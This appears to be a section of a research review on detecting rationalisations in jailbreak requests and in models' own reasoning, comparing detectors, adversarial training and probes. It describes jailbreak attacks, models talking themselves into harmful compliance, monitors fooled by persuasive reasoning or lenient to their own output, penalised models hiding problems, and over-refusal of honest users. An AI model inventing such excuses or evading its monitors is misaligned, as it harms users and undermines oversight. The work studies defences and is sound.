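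This looks inconsistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models trained on refusals of plain requests still complied with 72% and 92% of persuasion attacks. The difference could arise because *AttentionSwitch* does not test persuasion separately and because its models had already learned to refuse. Without the defence, they rejected between 43% and 87% of the harmful prompts, and the training targets came from refusals they already gave. The defence may therefore have made an existing behaviour more consistent, which is easier than teaching a new one.

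The protection was weaker when the attacker could adapt to it. Obidov and colleagues ran two attacks directly against the defended models, again after training on plain requests. The models rejected 85% of attempts on average, and DeepSeek-7B rejected about 72%. An employee who rewords an excuse after each refusal is adapting in a similar but milder way.

### The cost to honest users

Distributional adversarial training lowered Llama3-8B's score on XSTest from 0.66 to 0.46. XSTest measures whether a model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. CAT also lowered the score to 0.46, so training on generated prompts did not reduce it further on this model. It did on Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.75 before training, 0.54 after CAT and 0.46 after distributional training. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. Llama3-8B's MMLU score, for example, was 0.638 before training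 and 0.639 after.

It is unclear how much adversarial training reduces the share of harmless requests a model answers, because the reported scores before training differ. Dékány and colleagues report that Llama3-8B answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests before CAT and 48% after. Hu and colleagues report similar scores after training, but their results imply a drop of 20 points rather than 50. The two groups probably scored the test or set up the model differently.

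Training on persuasive text had a milder effect, leaving Llama at 84%. Circuit breakers appear to have no drawback in the results of Hu and colleagues, with a score of 0.67, but the circuit-breaker training data included XSTest, so the models may have learned to answer those particular requests.

XSTest, like the over-refusal test in the Intent-FT study, has no honest requests whose reasons sound like excuses, so these scores could understate or overstate the harm to the employee with the signed log.

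### Comparing it with a rationalisation detector

Adversarial training and rationalisation detection would both have to cope with "nobody reads these forms", but they prepare a model for it differently.

| | Rationalisation detector | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies in training | The reason attached to a request, in sound and unsound forms | The wording or embeddings of a harmful request |
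| What the model learns to produce | A verdict on the reason | A safe answer |
| Success on a new strategy | It flags the rationalisation at a fixed false-alarm rate | The strategy obtains no harmful answer |
| Harm to honest users | False alarms | Over-refusal |

Adversarial training encourages a model to refuse without considering the excuse, as it can when asked to enter a false inspection date. This works when no reason could justify the act, but it works badly for the restricted file. A model that has learned to ignore the reasons people give would refuse even an employee with real approval, while a detector's flag could lead the assistant to ask for proof.

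The published numbers don't allow a ranking. Hawkins and colleagues' classifier missed 8% of ethical appeals after training without them, while generated prompts beat the four earlier defences at least 77% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that detectors transfer better. But the 8% counts each prompt once, and a prompt that escapes a detector may still meet a refusal. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any attempt on a request works, and some of their attacks had 1,000 attempts. With $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

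$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an 88% success rate over 1,000 attempts would require only a 0.21% chance of success per attempt, and Fable 5.1's rate of 7.63% per persuasion attempt would become about 80% over 20 attempts. Attempts on the same request aren't really independent, but the example shows how much the success rate depends on whether it is counted per attempt or over many attempts.

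Studies also use different definitions of a successful attack. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies whose criteria range from the absence of a refusal to a breach of a company's safety policy. It counts an attack as successful only if the response completely answers the original harmful question. In the past-tense experiments, the 88% success rate against GPT-4o came from one automated judge, while two others gave 65% and 73%.

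A fair comparison would train both systems on the same requests and justification strategies, withhold the same strategies from both, and allow the same number of attempts. It would also include legitimate requests that use the withheld strategies. It could include Intent-FT too, since that method trains on disguised requests but also produces a statement about each one.

The detector would have to work together with an answering model, because a verdict alone neither causes nor prevents harm. If every flag blocks a harmful answer, the attack success rate of the pair is

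$$m \times c$$

where $m$ is the detector's miss rate and $c$ is the share of missed requests that the answering model fulfils. With invented figures, a detector that misses 30% of a new strategy would allow a 15% success rate if the model fulfils half of those requests. If the model fulfils 90% of them, perhaps because the excuses that fool the detector also persuade the model, the rate would be 27%. Adversarial training could lower $c$, so a developer might get the most protection from using both, provided that their combined refusals of honest requests stay acceptable.

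## Does detection carry over to the model's own rationalisations?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in that reasoning they can invent excuses that no user has given. Suppose the factory employee asks for the false inspection date without giving a reason. The model might write "they are probably correcting a typing mistake" and fill in the form. A developer who has trained a detector on employees' messages would want to know whether it also catches excuses the model invents.

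Moving from an employee's message to a model's own reasoning is a bigger change than introducing a new strategy in the employee's message. The writer is now a model, with its own habits of phrasing. The employee's plea was a single line, but the model's excuse sits among hundreds of words of planning and doubt, often close to a correct statement that the request is harmful. An employee writes to persuade an assistant that may refuse, whereas a model's reasoning has nobody to persuade, so it may lack the pleading tone of the messages the detector was trained on. If the same model also judges the excuse, whatever led it to make up the excuse may also lead it to judge the excuse sound.

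A change in the form of the text can by itself make detection harder. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that moderation tools trained on questions and answers struggled to find unsafe content in reasoning. According to *TRACE* (2026), how well such tools work on reasoning remains largely unexplored.

### Excuses that no user gave

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a set of harmful requests, but after the further training they did so for between 60% and 95%. In 20% to 60% of the failures, the model's reasoning contained at least one sentence that gave a reason not to refuse, although the user had given none.

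Yong and Bach sorted 100 of these cases, from five models, into six types. The table illustrates the types with invented examples based on the inspection form.

| Type | What a model might write |
|---|---|
| Benign intent | "They are probably correcting a typing mistake." |
| Hypothetical situation | "This may be only a hypothetical question." |
| Positive rationalisation | "A clean record would protect jobs." |
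| Legal speculation | "Backdating may be legal where they are." |
| Educational purposes | "They may be studying how record fraud works." |
| Fictional scenarios | "The form may be a prop for a story." |

Only the third example resembles one of the employee's own reasons, "it saves jobs". Most of the others invent a fact about the user or the request. A detector trained on employees' excuses would therefore be tested on new strategies and a new writer at the same time. If it failed, the developer wouldn't know which change caused the failure.

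Invented facts are easier to check than false authority claims in one respect, because the detector doesn't need the firm's records. It can judge "they are probably correcting a typing mistake" from the conversation, where nobody mentioned a mistake. But it shouldn't flag every guess, because this one would have been reasonable if the employee had attached the signed log.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted excuses from five models into three types. The most common by far was "warning", in which the model assumes that adding a disclaimer makes a harmful answer acceptable. It accounted for more than 55% of cases in each model, but it isn't one of Yong and Bach's six types.

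In more than 85% of Yong and Bach's cases, the model's reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, but the model helped anyway. When the researchers asked directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because every request in the test was harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. But the reasoning shows that recognising harm often didn't stop the models from helping, and the same could be true of recognising an excuse.

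Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find the excuses by prompting it, without fine-tuning. They compared its answers with their own labels for 250 pieces of reasoning. GPT-5 missed 7% of the pieces that contained an excuse, and about 94% of those it flagged did contain one. A capable model can evidently spot another model's excuses when asked. However, the prompt described several of the types, including educational and fictional purposes, so this didn't test whether GPT-5 recognises unfamiliar ones.

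All six types of excuse had a similar effect inside the model. The researchers measured its internal activity along two directions, one linked to compliance and the other to the model's assessment of how harmful the request is. Across 102 labelled examples, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they had the model regenerate the sentence until it was no longer an excuse, the scores barely changed.

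A detector that monitored this shift might catch a seventh type of excuse, but Yong and Bach did not build one. It would also need testing on sound reasons such as the signed log, which should also make a request seem less harmful.

### What 50 safety examples changed

Yong and Bach then retrained one of the models, s1.1-7B, on its 1,000 science and mathematics examples plus 50 safety examples. They took the 50 from a set of 1,000 that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected in *STAR-1*. Each safety example has a harmful request, reasoning about a safety policy, and a safe answer.

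| Test | Attack success rate before | After adding 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| Requests in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| Answers with a prefilled opening | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The model's scores in science and mathematics didn't fall. In a similar Llama model, using the whole STAR-1 set instead of 5% of it lowered the success rate of plain requests only slightly further, from 8.1% to 7.8%.

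The safety data doesn't appear to have taught the model the six types of excuse. Its policies cover eight categories of harm, such as violence, privacy and misinformation. They mention educational, historical, hypothetical and fictional contexts only in passing, mostly to explain when the model may answer. In the published sample, a user asks where to hire a hacker, and the reasoning cites the rule against helping with crimes and leads to a refusal, with no discussion of any excuse. Some other examples may discuss excuses, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and is itself prone to them. Yong and Bach searched the original science and mathematics data for phrases such as "maybe the user" and found none, but they don't report doing the same for the safety data.

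The model mostly learned to refuse rather than to stop making excuses, so the transfer from policies to excuses is less impressive than it looks. About 37% of its safe answers still came after reasoning that contained an excuse. Its internal compliance score had fallen, and Yong and Bach think this is why the excuses no longer led to unsafe answers.

The 37% may also include excuses the model considered and rejected. In the paper's example of a failed self-jailbreak, the model reasons that it should refuse even if the user is curious or in an educational setting. A good detector of rationalisations would reach the same conclusion. A test on models' reasoning therefore has to distinguish excuses the model accepts from those it only mentions. This problem hardly arises with an employee's one-line plea.

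The experiment can't show whether the written reasoning mattered, because it has no comparison model trained on the same 50 requests with plain refusals. It also doesn't show how the model treats honest requests that resemble harmful ones.

### How well can a model judge motivated reasoning?

Judging the quality of the reason was enough for a user's message, but a developer checking a model's reasoning also wants to know whether the model settled on its conclusion before it reasoned towards it. Some biased reasoning contains no obvious excuse.

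Howe and Carroll (2025) created such cases deliberately in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a habit, such as choosing a small immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles (a "constitution") that required the opposite, and asked it to reason about a new choice. As training progressed, the model followed the constitution less often and increasingly twisted its principles to support the habit. This happened whether models were trained to prefer safe options or risky ones, so their arguments depended on the training rather than the merits of the choice.

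One model, trained to comply with harmful requests, wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to social change. This is a moral reframing much like "it saves jobs", but the model generated it itself.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can accurately record biased thinking, so checking the record's accuracy won't reveal the bias. The lie-detection experiments involve unfaithful explanations, which are a different problem from motivated reasoning, although one answer can have both.

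To measure motivated reasoning, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the constitution, the question and the reasoning, then give a score from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher also scored 50 examples on the same scale. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. With scores of 1 and 2 counted as genuine and the rest as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80.

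That is higher than human annotators' agreement on manipulation or moralisations. But the figure comes from one human rater and covers only one of the five training conditions. If both verdicts were about equally common, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.63 to 0.97. The task may also have been easier, because the judge was given the rules. It could often have scored well by flagging reasoning that ended in a choice that went against the constitution, without finding the flaw in the argument.

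Llama 3 8B was a poor judge of reasoning produced by a version of itself that had received extra training. Howe and Carroll disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts. They also found that small monitors can be persuaded by the reasoning they read. So a developer who fine-tunes a small model as a cheap way to detect employees' excuses should not assume that it can safely be used to monitor a model's reasoning.

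Training the reasoning model on the detector's verdicts would also be risky. Howe and Carroll cite Baker and colleagues, who found in 2025 that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide the problem.

### When the judge wrote the text

A detector may also be more lenient towards its own output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the user's message in a new conversation contained the action. At other times the model rated the action immediately after producing it, or in reply to a follow-up question.

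In one experiment, models rated code fixes that the researchers could check by running tests. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct fixes from incorrect ones.

| Where the rating took place | Another author's fix | The model's own fix |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | – | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Same response as the fix | 0.99 | 0.89 |

If the scores follow the same bell curves as in the lie-detection example, at a 5% false-alarm rate an AUROC of 0.99 means catching 95% of bad fixes, and 0.89 means catching 54%. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own earlier turn, and it was strongest when the model had written the code itself. Giving one of the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

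A developer who tests a detector on saved examples from other models would miss this weakness, as the middle column shows. A fairly simple remedy is to copy the reasoning into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Khullar and colleagues tested how models judge actions, not reasons, but a model that underrates the risk of its own action could easily accept its own excuse for it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the effect of position by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. The blind spot is the proportion by which the model's success rate falls when the error appears to be its own:

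$$B = 1-\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{error in own turn})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{error in user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own turn, $B$ is 0.65. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 0.645 on tests that were mostly arithmetic and mathematics. They left many errors uncorrected even though they had the knowledge to correct them.

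The blind spot explains less about mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui moved a model's own uncorrected errors into the user's message, the model caught only 4% to 11% of them, and it may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. A model might also miss its own excuse because it judges it to be sound, and showing it the excuse in a new conversation would then do little to help.

Tsui found that common fine-tuning datasets contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway, and that fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76%. A detector trained only on employees' messages would have the same gap, because its data would contain no excuses in the model's own turns. Adding examples of the model correcting its own excuses might help, though Tsui's experiments concern factual and logical errors.

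### Detecting it before the model writes anything

A probe reads the model's internal activity instead of its text, so it can avoid errors caused by persuasive wording. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag in the formatting that marked one choice as correct. They labelled the model's reasoning "motivated" if it switched to the hinted answer and "aligned" if it would have chosen that answer anyway.

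They trained probes to distinguish the two, leaving out most cases where the reasoning openly mentioned the hint. Probes that read the model's activity before it had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model prompted to read all of the reasoning, and probes applied at the end did better.

The model's internal activity at the end of the reasoning still contained information about the hint. In one experiment with the Qwen model, a probe identified the answer the hint favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, although the text never mentioned the hint.

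The early probes were much too unreliable to use alone. When the test also included cases where the model would resist the hint, their AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. Under the bell-curve assumption, they would catch only about 14% to 36% of motivated cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-5-nano is also a modest baseline, and excluding cases that mentioned the hint removed the ones that a reader of the text would have found easiest.

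These results don't show transfer to new kinds of motivated reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, dataset and type of hint, and tested it on new questions from the same combination. They report no test on a type of hint or dataset left out of training, although their data would allow one. For example, they could train a probe on experts' suggestions and test it on formatting tags.

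The probes also detect something different from a bad reason. Some hints point to the right answer, so a model might switch to the hinted answer and then give a correct argument for it. That would be rationalisation in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's sense, but not under the definition used for users' messages. A probe applied before the model starts reasoning also can't assess the quality of that reasoning. It may be useful as an early warning, but its success would be little evidence about whether a detector can identify why "everyone does it" fails to justify a false date.

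### The two missing tests

The most direct test would be to train a model on users' justifications and see whether it flags its own. Researchers could also train it on its own rationalisations and test it on users' messages. No published study has done either, and the closest ones leave gaps even when the training and test examples come from the same writer.

| Trained on | Tested on users' messages | Tested on models' reasoning |
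|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | Hawkins and colleagues: jailbreaks, with strategies withheld | No direct test |
| Models' reasoning | Mao and colleagues: conduct only | Mirtaheri and Belkin: familiar hints only |

Mao and colleagues come closest to the reverse test. They collected 15,000 harmful requests and had a model reason about each one. A classifier looked for self-jailbreaks in the reasoning, and the model then wrote a correction aimed at the type of excuse it had used. In one version of the method, the original reasoning stays in the training example but doesn't count towards the loss:

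$$L=-\sum_{t\in S}\log p(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

This loss is like the one for written explanations, but it counts only the positions in $S$, which cover the correction and the final answer. The model therefore learns to follow its excuse with a correction, but not to produce the excuse.

This training made Qwen3-8B more resistant to attacks written by users or by other programs. The success rate fell from 82% to 27% for repeated rewriting and from 39% to 8% for WildJailbreak. When the loss also included the original reasoning, the rates fell only to 60% and 22%, so training on the corrections alone gave more protection.

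Mao and colleagues measured whether the model gave harmful answers, not whether it recognised the plea in the request, so their results don't show that learning to catch its own excuses makes a model better at catching other people's. They also withheld none of their three types of excuse from training. SafeKey, a rival method that doesn't correct excuses by type, reduced the success of rewriting further, to 13%, though it also weakened the model's reasoning more. Correcting the model's own excuses may therefore not have been necessary for the protection.

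Researchers could run a small version of the first test on existing data. Yong and Bach's 250 labelled pieces of reasoning contain nearly 8,300 sentences, enough to measure how many excuses a detector trained on users' messages would miss. To find out why it missed them, they would have to change one thing at a time. They could put the excuse "everyone does it" in a short message from an employee, then in a long one, and then in a model's reasoning about the same form. If detection fell only at the last step, the length of the text would not be the cause. They could then show the same reasoning to a different model to see whether the detector was failing on models' reasoning in general or only on its own reasoning.
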